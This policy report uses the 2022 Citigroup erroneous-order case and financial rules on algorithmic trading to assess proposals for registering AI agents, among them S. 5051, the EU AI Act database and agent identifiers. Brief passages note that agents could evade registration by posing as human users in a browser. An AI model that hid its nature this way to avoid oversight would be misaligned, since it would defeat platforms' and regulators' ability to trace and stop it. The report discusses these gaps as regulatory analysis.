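On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The UK had left the EU by then but had kept the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, had authorised the firm and regulated it together with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning almost minute by minute.

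A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader planned to offset part of the risk by selling a basket of European shares. The order screen had separate fields for the value of the basket and the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,684.

The trader checked the total, but it was wrong. Because the price feed was down, the software had multiplied the units by minus one instead of the previous day's closing price. The screen showed minus 58 million, as the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

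A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft block, meant to warn about any basket worth more than $100 million, appeared without the basket's value because of the missing price. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

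The FCA's figures show where the orders went:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithm's system did not accept others | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended others after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could go on trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

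Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, about 24 times the intended amount but only 0.3 percent of the basket. The controls only partly explain why it did not sell more. The seven orders failed because of missing data and markets closed for a holiday. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the whole day, which left time to notice the mistake. If the algorithm had sold at once, the same controls might have let through much more.

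A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had not installed one in London. London did have a hard block on each order within a basket, but its $2 billion limit was too high to be much use. The firm also had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far, but staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent when the pandemic began and had not reviewed it in the two years since.

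The monitoring was worse. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European share prices fell, that desk phoned others in the firm and checked the news to find out why. A second team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and tried again four hours later.

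The trader found the mistake at 9:07, eleven minutes after sending the order, when another screen showed a large and growing short position. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, but by then Citigroup had sold shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4 percent from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

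### The warnings Citigroup had received

Citigroup's supervisors had known for years that its controls were weak. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) lists criticism of its controls in every year from 2018 to 2021. In August 2020 the PRA wrote to trading firms about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades, and asked each firm to assess itself. Citigroup replied in March 2021 that it had weaknesses in all 11 areas the PRA had raised, and listed 59 things to fix.

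In August 2020, the firm's own auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, including in the system that the trader used in 2022. They warned that mistaken orders could "potentially cause market disruption".

In an earlier, smaller accident in May 2021, a Citigroup program sent more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second, until staff stopped it by hand. A few months before, Citigroup had switched off one set of duplicate checks, and a software bug had switched off others too, including the one that should have caught repeated orders. The firm's monitors therefore received no alert, and the exchange noticed the problem first. As at Knight Capital, a change to one part of the system had disabled a safeguard in another. The PRA found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow an order through all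 of them.

In November 2021 the PRA told Citigroup to commission an outside review of its high-frequency trading technology. The basket order came less than six months later. Citigroup then took three days to cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and eleven days to install the block on whole baskets.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The German regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German arm a further €12,975,000 for lacking effective limits and controls against mistaken orders (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German firm had outsourced its monitoring, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator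 Fines Citi for ‘Fat Finger’ Trades* (2024), but remained responsible for it.

An authority with a register knows who is active and whom to contact. The PRA already had this information, along with four years of correspondence and the firm's own list of 59 planned fixes, but it had not ordered the firm to install a particular control by a particular date. Authorisation did make it much easier to investigate the accident and punish the firm. The fines may also have made other banks more careful, but they came two years after the accident.

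### What supervisors found afterwards

The crash of May 2022 led ESMA to look more closely at pre-trade controls. It first sent questionnaires to a sample of investment firms. In January 2024 it announced a coordinated review by national authorities. The scope included how firms set their limits, how they used hard and soft blocks, who was in charge of them, and what happened when a firm outsourced its trading to a country outside the EU (ESMA, 2024). In July 2025 ESMA reported that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust" (statement reproduced in Mondo Visione, *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls*, 2025). The statement does not give the number of firms that fell short.

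In February 2026 ESMA followed up with a supervisory briefing, a non-binding guide for national authorities. ESMA (2026) says it concentrated on areas where national supervision had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing. The briefing also explains what an algorithm is, eight years after the rules began to apply. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a firm trades by algorithm if a computer decides even one detail of an order, apart from where to send it, whether or not a person approves the order before it goes out. CMS also reports that ESMA now considers professional trading without algorithms to be the exception.

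ESMA was also concerned that some firms use algorithms without realising it, because they buy software that has them built in. Such a firm will not notify anyone, even if it is honest. Under the briefing, a firm that uses a bought-in algorithm is fully responsible for it and should be able to stop it without the supplier's consent. If a client with direct electronic access is not an investment firm, its broker alone is responsible for compliance. There may be more such clients after the 2024 change.

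ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory pre-trade controls and strongly recommends soft blocks. It wants firms to choose their limits using data and to review them regularly, which Citigroup had not done with its 15 percent threshold. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* adds that the checks should be cumulative, so that nobody can avoid a limit by splitting a large order into small ones.

The briefing also covers AI, which MiFID II does not mention. Firms should explain in their self-assessments how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and their compliance staff should have at least a general understanding of how the systems work. Firms have to retest an algorithm after any material change. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* points out that a model may change in many small steps, none of which seems important enough to trigger a test, and may end up behaving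 quite differently from the version the firm tested.

In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that mainly trade their own money, the kind the CFTC had wanted to register. It draws on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request, and meetings. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and they released new algorithms cautiously, some starting with small pilot trades. The self-assessments were better than those in a similar review in 2018.

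The FCA was less happy with what lay behind the controls:

- Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6 altogether, such as outsourcing and the training of compliance staff.
- Some compliance staff knew too little about algorithms to challenge the people who built them.
- Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's tests.
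- Some firms had out-of-date policies, or had not written down what counted as a material change.
- Some had invested too little in watching for market abuse, and left a few staff to deal with a large number of alerts.

The FCA gave few numbers, so "some" could mean two firms or five. It said in a reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required attestations, formal assurances that a firm will put things right, from two of the ten firms. It is still striking that several firms left out parts of an assessment that they knew their supervisor could read. A firm assessing itself may not look very hard for its own failings, and the supervisor has to read the assessment carefully to notice what is missing.

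### Did the rules reduce disruption?

These reviews mostly provide evidence about compliance. They show that hundreds of firms notified regulators, that most investment firms have pre-trade controls, and that UK paperwork has improved. It is much harder to tell whether markets had fewer accidents as a result.

The pandemic is the closest thing to a test of the rules. Respondents to ESMA's consultation thought the calm working of EU markets in early 2020 showed that the rules were adequate. A few months later, when the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT, Heath Tarbert cited the same period of volatility as a sign that US futures markets could manage without the regulation. If markets with and without a register came through equally well, the register probably was not the main reason.

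The EU rules also do not deserve full credit for the spread of pre-trade controls among European firms. The rules require these controls, but FIA's surveys found that they had also become widespread in the US futures industry, where the CFTC never required traders to register. Still, the EU rules may have persuaded the more careless firms to catch up, and they gave supervisors grounds to punish those that did not.

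The hard blocks stopped more than half of Citigroup's basket before it reached the algorithm, so the accident does not prove that the rules failed either. Nobody can say how many smaller mistakes such blocks have stopped at other firms, because blocked orders do not make the news.

The evidence on costs is just as thin. ESMA judged that one kind of authorisation was not worth the money, but did not publish an estimate of what firms spend on notifications, testing or self-assessments. The firms that complained of burdens did not give ESMA a total either. It is therefore hard to say whether the rules were worth their cost, even assuming they prevented some accidents.

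Differences between countries could have helped to show whether the rules work. National authorities differed in whether they collected information on brokers' clients with direct electronic access and whether they licensed foreign high-frequency firms. ESMA mostly treated these differences as a defect to be removed, which is reasonable since its job is to make supervision consistent. But it could also have compared how often exchanges in each country had to halt trading or cancel mistaken trades, before and after January 2018. That would be better evidence than another round of self-assessments.

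## Current proposals to register AI agents

S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, is probably the most detailed plan for an AI agent register. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it on 21 July 2026. It covers agents that people use on large online platforms, for example to shop, book travel or run a social media account. The agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law.

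Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June and invited comments. The draft spells out how each of its main parts would work. The bill introduced later, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes, has the same main parts.

### Access in exchange for duties

The bill mainly aims to promote competition. A platform that offers its own shopping agent has a reason to keep other companies' agents out. Tech Policy Press gives the example of an Amazon customer who wants her own agent to manage her purchases. The bill would require Amazon to admit that agent on fair terms. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to serve her interests rather than Amazon's.

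The CFTC asked traders to register to continue what they were already doing, and most of them saw costs and no benefit. S. 5051 would give registered agent providers a right to access platforms that might otherwise exclude them. Small startups may therefore support the register, while large platforms have more reason to oppose it.

The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office gives another reason for registration, which is to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. It cites "This Is Your Digital Life", the personality quiz through which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. But Facebook already knew who ran the quiz and had allowed it on its platform. The harm came from what the developer did afterwards, and a register would have helped only if someone had checked how the developer used the data.

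### Which agents and platforms count

The bill covers "custodial user agents", which the June draft defines as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". For example, a user might let an agent spend up to $150 a week on groceries and could withdraw that permission at any time.

The definition does not mention AI, so a simple program that reorders printer ink every month could count. It also includes good behaviour, such as transparency, in what makes something an agent, so the provider of an agent that hides what it is doing could argue that the duties do not apply. The FTC would probably reject this argument, but Congress could easily rule it out by changing the definition.

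A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It can be a shop, social network, personal finance service or AI service. An agent that works only on a company's internal database or a small hotel's website would not need a registered provider.

The draft defines a provider as anyone who "operates or offers" such an agent, which covers many deployers as well as the companies that build agents. The definition expressly includes a person who runs an agent only for herself, so someone who downloads free software to do her own shopping would first have to register with a federal agency.

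Some agents could also bypass the register. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill has agents enter a platform through a separate electronic interface made for them. It does not address agents that take over a user's browser and click through the ordinary website as if they were the user. If platforms cannot tell such an agent from a person, its provider can skip registration and still reach the same accounts.

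### Getting onto the register

Under the draft, a provider must register before any of its agents uses a platform's agent interface. The FTC may accept self-attestation, in which the provider declares that it meets the standard terms. The FTC or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.

The draft does not say whether an agent can work before it is evaluated. It probably can, since access depends on registration and not on the evaluation. A careless provider could then have access to people's accounts for almost six months before anyone evaluated its agent. The draft also does not say what happens after a bad evaluation. The FTC can remove a provider for breaking its duties, but the draft gives it no separate power to remove one for failing the evaluation.

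It is also unclear what the FTC would evaluate. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a registry of "trusted AI agents", but the draft would register their providers instead. A provider that registered with a simple shopping agent might not have to file anything new before adding one that manages bank accounts. The FTC could prevent this through the special terms it may set for particular uses, which can account for risks to privacy, money and personal safety.

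In the terms used for trading rules, the scheme starts close to notification and moves towards authorisation during the evaluation. How far it moves depends on the FTC's staff. If even 100,000 people registered agents they ran for themselves, the FTC and the certifiers would have to evaluate more than 500 registrations a day to meet the 180-day deadline.

Independent certifiers are meant to take on much of this work. They would publish standards at least as strict as the law and periodically check providers against them. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would assume that the provider complies until evidence showed otherwise. Biometric Update notes that this is neither an absolute safe harbour nor a blanket approval by the FTC. The FTC would usually have to prove its case in a lawsuit anyway, so the presumption may matter more when the agency evaluates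 registrations or decides which complaints to pursue.

The FTC could not recognise a certifier that any single provider or platform owned or controlled, or that earned most of its revenue from one of them. However, a certifier with ten equal customers, all of them agent providers, would pass this test even though all its revenue came from the companies it assessed. Knight Capital's compliance certificate and the gaps in British trading firms' self-assessments are reasons to be wary of formal assurances of this kind.

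### What an agent owes its user

The draft gives a registered agent duties like those of a lawyer or trustee towards a client. It must:

- protect the user's data, and use them only as far as the user's task reasonably requires, never for advertising or profiling;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing the user harm that it could reasonably foresee;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
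- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- pass its authority to another company's agent only if the user has specifically agreed, and only if that agent has the same duties.

Users cannot waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service. This prevents a provider from avoiding the duties in the most obvious way, by putting a waiver in terms that few people read.

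The duties are harder to apply to software than they sound. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The agent followed her instruction but may not have met her reasonable expectations. The bill does not settle whether she, the hotel, the platform or the provider should bear the loss, or when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract.

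Almost all of the duties protect the user, whereas trading rules were mainly meant to protect other people in the market. An agent that reserves forty restaurant tables so that its user can choose one at the last minute may be loyal to her but harm the restaurants. The draft would have several agencies form a working group on the harm that agents might do to businesses and the government through fraud, misuse or honest mistakes, but the group would only develop proposals.

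### Removing an agent

The FTC could deregister a provider if it or its agents break the duties. It could also seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. If an agent leaked 200,000 users' data, that would be 200,000 violations, so even a modest fine for each could ruin a small company.

The draft is somewhat inconsistent about how many violations trigger these penalties. One passage allows deregistration if an agent "has violated" the duties, which could mean once. Another holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents, if it already has a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent them. The difference matters a great deal because a provider with millions of users will have some agent errors every day.

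Platforms could act faster than the FTC. They could turn away an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent had repeatedly helped with fraud, or if its user had withdrawn permission. They could also set their own privacy and security standards, which they would have to file with the FTC for publication. A provider whose agent failed these standards would have 14 days (a provisional figure in the draft) to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. The platform could keep the agent out during that time.

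Platforms could also charge for heavy use. The section-by-section summary gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. CME Group's penalties for excessive messages address a similar problem, but an exchange does not usually compete with its traders. A platform with its own agent might set limits that favor that agent, which is why the bill lets providers ask the FTC to review those limits.

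The timetable looks tight. Under the draft, platforms would have to publish documentation for their agent interfaces 120 days after the bill became law. The FTC's rules for checking that a request really comes from a user's agent would be due 60 days later, as would technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Platforms might therefore have to design their interfaces before they knew how requests would have to be verified.

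### Where the US bills stand

The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows the bill's referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill does not appear to have moved since. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

The chances of a new version are better than in July, but still not good. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report on their plans. A register of consumer agents would fit under consumer safeguards. But a Republican objection had blocked one of Warner's other bills, on AI safety, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026), and the president can still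 veto what Congress passes.

Senator Mark Warner has also proposed a register of AI models. According to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), published by his office, his Secure AI Development Act would publicly list the most advanced models on the US market and require the National Security Agency to lead tests on them before release. Because many companies can build different agents on the same model, such a list could show which model an agent uses, but not who is using the agent or what it has permission to do.

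Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, prefers to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents. He promoted a planned bill to do this at a hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

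The EU's AI Act of 2024 already requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it to use. This rule mainly covers systems for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. Public authorities that deploy such a system must also register their use of it.

The provider of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, would enter its name and contact details, the program's purpose, a short description of the program's data and logic, and the countries where it is available. The provider would also file its declaration that the program meets the Act's requirements. Most entries will be public, but those for policing and border control go into a restricted section, and systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers. A provider that fails to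 register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure is the limit.

Most agents fall outside the database because the Act classifies systems by their purpose, not by how independently they act. A program that ranks job applicants for a manager to read is high-risk even if it does nothing else. An agent that books flights, pays invoices and answers a company's e-mail usually isn't, although it may do much more without anyone approving each step. If the company also lets it reject job applicants, the same software may become high-risk, and it may be unclear who should notice the change.

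Providers must also register a system that serves a listed purpose but that they judge too minor to be high-risk, such as a program that only puts job applications into a standard format. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this requirement, which would have left the authorities without a list of companies that had exempted their own systems. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to keep the requirement. They also agreed to postpone the rules for the listed purposes until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the database works in practice.

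### Identifiers for individual agents

Researchers have mostly asked how someone who encounters an agent can find out whose it is. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They developed the idea of identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which compares them to aircraft registrations. An investigator can learn about a plane's design from its model name, such as Boeing 747, but needs the registration to identify the individual plane.

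In this scheme, even a single chatbot session could have its own identifier, linked to information such as safety certificates, past incidents and whom to contact if it malfunctions. An airline that received 3,000 strange bookings from an agent could look up the agent's deployer and ask them to switch it off. Chan and colleagues think the case for identifiers is strongest for agents that can do a lot of harm, for instance by making payments or contacting people. Without a law, a bank could still encourage adoption by refusing to deal with agents that lacked an identifier.

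Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh connect identity with registration in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). Markets rely on institutions that establish who someone is and who must answer for a broken promise. A company, for instance, must register before it can do business under its own name, so people who deal with it know whom to sue. Agents that make deals on a large scale may need something similar.

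A shop needs an identifier to tell whether an agent belongs to a registered provider, but the identifier is of little use if nobody has checked the name behind it. S. 5051 includes both identifiers and registers, since NIST would have to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration status. CyberScoop describes the aim as letting people establish human ownership of the agents they run.

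Estonia announced an official code for AI agents in June 2026 and has since narrowed the plan to one agent per individual. This would make it easier to identify who is behind an agent, but many people will want several, perhaps one for shopping and another for work.

### Objections to registering agents

Consumer protection law already prohibits companies from lying about their agents, and fraud law still applies to a person who uses an agent to commit fraud. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule, which S. 5051 would provide. Davis Wright Tremaine also finds that existing law on unauthorised payments and cancelled contracts offers only partial analogies for what agents do.

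These are good arguments for new duties but weaker ones for a register. Congress could require agents to be loyal to their users, or make providers liable as Hawley wants, without requiring anyone to register. But as Knight showed, the prospect of a heavy loss does not always make a firm careful. Victims also have to find out whose agent did the damage before they can sue, and a register could help if agents carried identifiers that linked to it.

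A second worry, which is correct, is that criminals will not register. The usual reply is that registration makes them easier to exclude, just as a stolen car without number plates attracts attention. This works only where someone checks for registration. Futures exchanges do, because every order has to pass through them. Large platforms could check at the agent interface, but a criminal can send an agent through the ordinary website, disguised as a human customer. Nobody would check an agent that attacks a company's servers directly.

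The register may therefore do more about careless providers than about criminals. That would still be useful, but only if the regulator followed up, as the Knight and Citigroup cases showed.

The burden on small developers is a more serious problem for the June draft, because it sets no minimum size for providers. A student who offers a free agent to twenty friends would have the same duties as Google. Self-attestation would keep the cost of registering low, and the right of access may well be worth more to a startup than to a company that can negotiate its own deals with platforms. But the cost of certification and the risk of fines for each user are stronger objections. A similar burden turned farming companies and small traders against Regulation AT.

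A register may also expose users' private lives. A list of companies reveals little about their customers, but the draft also counts people who run their own agents as providers, so their names would be on the federal list too. The agents' records are more sensitive, because a year's worth could show what a user bought, whom she wrote to and which illnesses she asked about. The draft requires the agent to keep these records for the user, who can have them deleted. This protects her privacy, but it would also let a user who committed fraud through an agent destroy some of the evidence.

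The table compares the three designs that say most clearly who would register and why. The entries for S. 5051 follow the June draft.

| Design | Who registers | Trigger | What they file | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5051 | Anyone who offers or operates a custodial user agent | Use of the agent interface of a platform with more than 50 million US customers | A declaration of compliance, if the FTC accepts self-attestation | Deregistration, loss of access, and fines counted per affected user |
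| EU AI Act database | Providers of high-risk systems, and public authorities that deploy them | Sale or use for a purpose on the Act's list | Contact details, purpose, a short description and a declaration of conformity | For providers, fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| Identifiers (Chan and colleagues) | Mainly deployers | Contact with people or businesses that want an identifier | An identifier linked to certificates, incidents and a contact | Refusal by others to deal with the agent |

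## Deciding who registers and defining what is covered

A register needs a rule for who or what gets an entry and a definition of the activities that require registration. Financial regulators have registered three kinds of entity: the firm that trades, the people who design its algorithms, and the algorithm itself. Their definitions differ by only a few phrases, but critics of one CFTC draft thought its wording could increase the number of registrants from about a hundred to thousands.

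Two invented cases show what these choices would mean for AI agents. In case A, a provider has 200,000 users, whose shopping agents together make 60,000 purchases and 1.5 million requests a day. In case B, a hospital has one agent with administrator rights in its computer network. The agent makes only 200 requests a day, but it can create accounts, change settings and switch off machines. A mistake in case A will usually cost somebody the price of a purchase, while a mistake in case B could leave doctors without patient records.

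### Registering the firm

Regulation AT and MiFID II both put their duties on firms. A firm has money, records and an address, so an authority can inspect it, fine it or stop it from trading. A firm also tends to outlast its software. British regulators could fine Citigroup two years after its accident, whether or not the program was still in use.

A firm's entry contains little information about what its software does, and it isn't always obvious which firm should register. The CFTC asked in 2015 whether an investment fund or the manager who trades for it should count as the algorithmic trader. The Managed Funds Association, a trade body for hedge funds, warned that counting each fund or managed account could produce "tens of thousands" of AT Persons, compared with the CFTC's estimate of 420.

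A firm can also split itself into several companies to stay below a threshold. The CFTC's 2016 revision would have banned this and made companies under common control add up their trading. If the group's total exceeded the threshold, enough of its members would have had to register to bring the rest below it.

The CFTC would have spared firms already on its register in another role the unnecessary step of registering again as floor traders, but they would have had the same duties as new registrants. An agent register could treat banks and hospitals the same way, by adding duties to the licences they already hold.

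For AI agents, "the firm" could mean the provider or the deployer. In case A it should be the provider, which controls how all the agents behave. Registering the deployers could mean 200,000 entries, most of them for people buying groceries. In case B the hospital is the better choice, because it gave the agent its administrator rights and can take them away. The supplier may not know the agent has them.

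### Registering the people who design algorithms

FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, registers staff of member firms who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and those who supervise this work day to day. Since 30 January 2017 they have had to pass the Series 57 exam for securities traders, according to the National Law Review. They also have to take the same continuing education as other traders.

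FINRA's filing in the Federal Register (2016) explains why. Some algorithms had broken market rules, and FINRA thought their designers might not know those rules or might claim they did not have to know them. For example, the law restricts wash sales, in which the same trader is in effect both buyer and seller. A programmer who has never heard of them could easily write two programs that trade with each other.

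Suppose a head trader describes a strategy to a lead developer, who runs a team of programmers. The trader and the lead developer must both register, but the junior programmers do not have to. If the firm buys a finished algorithm, the outside designers do not have to register, but the employee who monitors it does.

The SEC (2016) approved the rule less than two months after FINRA filed it. The agency received one comment letter, which supported the plan but asked for a clearer definition and enough time to find out who had to register. The rule was much less ambitious than Regulation AT. It applied to firms that already belonged to FINRA and did not give anyone access to source code.

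FINRA asked firms how many people would have to register and what compliance would cost, but nobody gave an estimate. FINRA also conceded that the exam might discourage some developers from taking these jobs.

The rule's benefits are also limited. It gives FINRA a named person who should understand both the strategy and the code, and whom it can discipline. But it does not cover staff who only install an algorithm or test its connections. The technician at Knight Capital who failed to copy the new code to the eighth server would probably not have needed to register, and an exam on securities rules would not have taught anyone to check the installation.

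The responsible designer of an AI agent would be harder to identify. The lead engineer in case A may have written the shopping instructions, but much of the agent's behaviour comes from a general model that hundreds of people at another company may have trained. None of them is primarily responsible for how it buys groceries. FINRA's test for a significant modification is also hard to apply to agents. A change to a strategy's logic normally counts, while a change of data supplier does not. A provider that replaces one company's model with another's is changing supplier, but it may also be changing almost all of the agent's logic.

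FINRA's treatment of purchased software fits case B better. The hospital could name an employee who must monitor the agent and know how to stop it.

### Registering each algorithm

India has gone furthest in registering algorithms themselves. In February 2025 its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued rules for retail investors who trade by algorithm, and it phased them in up to April 2026. A broker needs the stock exchange's approval for each algorithm it offers these investors and for later changes to it. Every order from an algorithm carries an identifier issued by the exchange. Investors who write their own programs must register them through their broker if the programs send orders faster than a set rate.

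SEBI is stricter about "black boxes", algorithms whose logic the user cannot see or reproduce. Their providers must register as research analysts and keep a research report on each algorithm. If they change the logic, they must register the algorithm again.

These rules let an exchange trace a bad order to one algorithm and stop that algorithm without cutting off the broker's other customers. But they also require many approvals, which delay useful changes as well as harmful ones. If a provider finds a dangerous error and approval of the repair takes several days, it must either withdraw the algorithm or leave customers with the faulty version while it waits.

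Regulators also have to decide what counts as one algorithm. In 2013, the CFTC asked which of the many algorithms in a trading system should carry an identifier, and how large a change would require a new one. ESMA's briefing of February 2026 describes a similar problem with trading strategies. A firm can treat its trading in many products and markets as a single strategy, or claim to have thousands. ESMA now defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a trading objective through one or more algorithms. This helps, but firms still have much freedom in how they describe their objectives.

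Case A could count as one agent, because all the agents run on the same software, or as 200,000, because each has its own user, budget and permissions. Registering the provider once and having it issue an identifier for each agent seems much more practical than asking an authority to approve every agent. India's black-box rule would be especially hard to apply, because even the provider cannot fully explain a large AI model's logic, and each update may change it.

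### Scopino's argument for covering software

Gregory Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age* (2015) that US law should prepare for software that does the work of brokers and advisers in the futures markets.

Scopino argued from precedent. Congress had usually extended registration to a group after learning that its members could cheat customers, manipulate prices or endanger the market. In 1992, for example, it required floor traders to register after an undercover FBI operation found that some of them had helped brokers cheat customers. Prosecutors had charged 46 floor brokers and traders in 1989. Scopino thought the same reasoning applied to firms with automated systems, because those systems could also manipulate a market or disrupt it by malfunctioning.

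But software is not a legal person, so it cannot register, and the CFTC cannot sue it. Scopino therefore wanted firms to register if they use automated systems and have trading privileges or direct access to an exchange. He also proposed a separate scheme to identify the systems and their algorithms. In time this could become a "pseudo-registration requirement", with proficiency standards for software and a way to disqualify unfit programs.

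The first part of his plan resembles Regulation AT, which the CFTC proposed later that year. The second part is more original, but a ban on a program is harder to enforce than a ban on a person, because a company can copy the program, change a few lines and give it a new name. The authority would have to hold the company responsible for the replacement, so it would still need to register the company.

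### Two definitions of algorithmic trading

The table compares the CFTC's definition of 2015 with the one in MiFID II, phrase by phrase.

| Part of the definition | CFTC | MiFID II |
|---|---|---|
| Type of trading | Futures and related contracts on a US exchange | Financial instruments |
| Decision-maker | "One or more computer algorithms or systems" | "A computer algorithm" |
| Decisions that count | Any decision about an order, with 11 examples, including the product, the venue and how to split the order | "Individual parameters of orders", such as timing, price, quantity and handling after submission |
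| Human role | Exempt only if a person enters every detail and leaves the software no discretion | "Limited or no human intervention" |
| Submission | Electronic | Not specified |
| Programs that only choose a venue | Covered | Exempt |

The CFTC's wording on the human role is clearer than "limited", which could mean that a trader checks one order in ten or glances at all of them. An EU regulation that the UK has kept is meant to settle this. According to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, human intervention is limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of creating or carrying out an order "according to pre-determined parameters".

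That last phrase could create a loophole for AI agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes older trading programs, which follow fixed rules, from agents that adapt their strategy as the market changes. A firm might therefore argue that its agent has no pre-determined parameters and so is not trading by algorithm. Exempting a program because it is less predictable would be perverse, and ESMA's briefing includes strategies based on machine learning. A law on agents could avoid this argument if it defined them by what they can do rather than by how they reach a decision.

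Both definitions leave out software that only tells a trader about an opportunity. The CFTC also said that an automatic risk check does not turn a manual order into an algorithmic one. This is sensible, because requiring firms to register when they add a safety check would discourage them from adding one. An agent register should likewise exclude programs that only block suspicious payments.

### The dispute over order routers

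MiFID II and FINRA both exempt routers that only choose where to send an order. The CFTC wanted to include them because it thought they could disrupt a market as badly as other automated systems, and it gave Knight Capital's router as its example.

Knight's failure is weak evidence of the danger of a program that only picks an exchange, because Knight's router also split customers' orders into smaller ones. ESMA lists order splitting as algorithmic trading, and FINRA confirmed that its rule covers routers that split orders. Knight's router would therefore have met all three definitions.

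The CFTC's better arguments were that it expected most firms with automated routers to automate other decisions too, and that it thought an exemption would complicate the rules. But including routers added to the number of firms that might have to register. The Managed Funds Association calculated that if only half of the registered fund managers and trading advisers used a program to carry out their orders, at least 1,270 of them would be AT Persons. The CFTC kept routers in its 2016 revision because nobody had given it persuasive evidence that they were less risky, though it had not offered much evidence that simple routers were dangerous.

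The exemption would be riskier for AI agents. A simple order router chooses between exchanges that can all handle the order, but an agent that forwards files can send them anywhere. If the hospital's agent sent a patient's records to the wrong address, it would do serious harm even though it hadn't changed them.

### The dispute over direct electronic access

The CFTC's 2015 test for direct electronic access, which helped decide who had to register, depended on whether a trader "routed" an order through the clearing broker. The CFTC used "routed" to refer to the order's physical path.

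This wording was a problem for people who used ordinary trading software from companies such as Bloomberg and Trading Technologies. A broker might provide the software and set its limits, while the software company owned and ran it. An order could pass through the broker's limits without passing through the broker's own computers. CME Group warned that if such orders counted as direct, the rule would apply to thousands of firms instead of about a hundred. The exchange operator ICE thought a broad reading could cover the vast majority of market participants.

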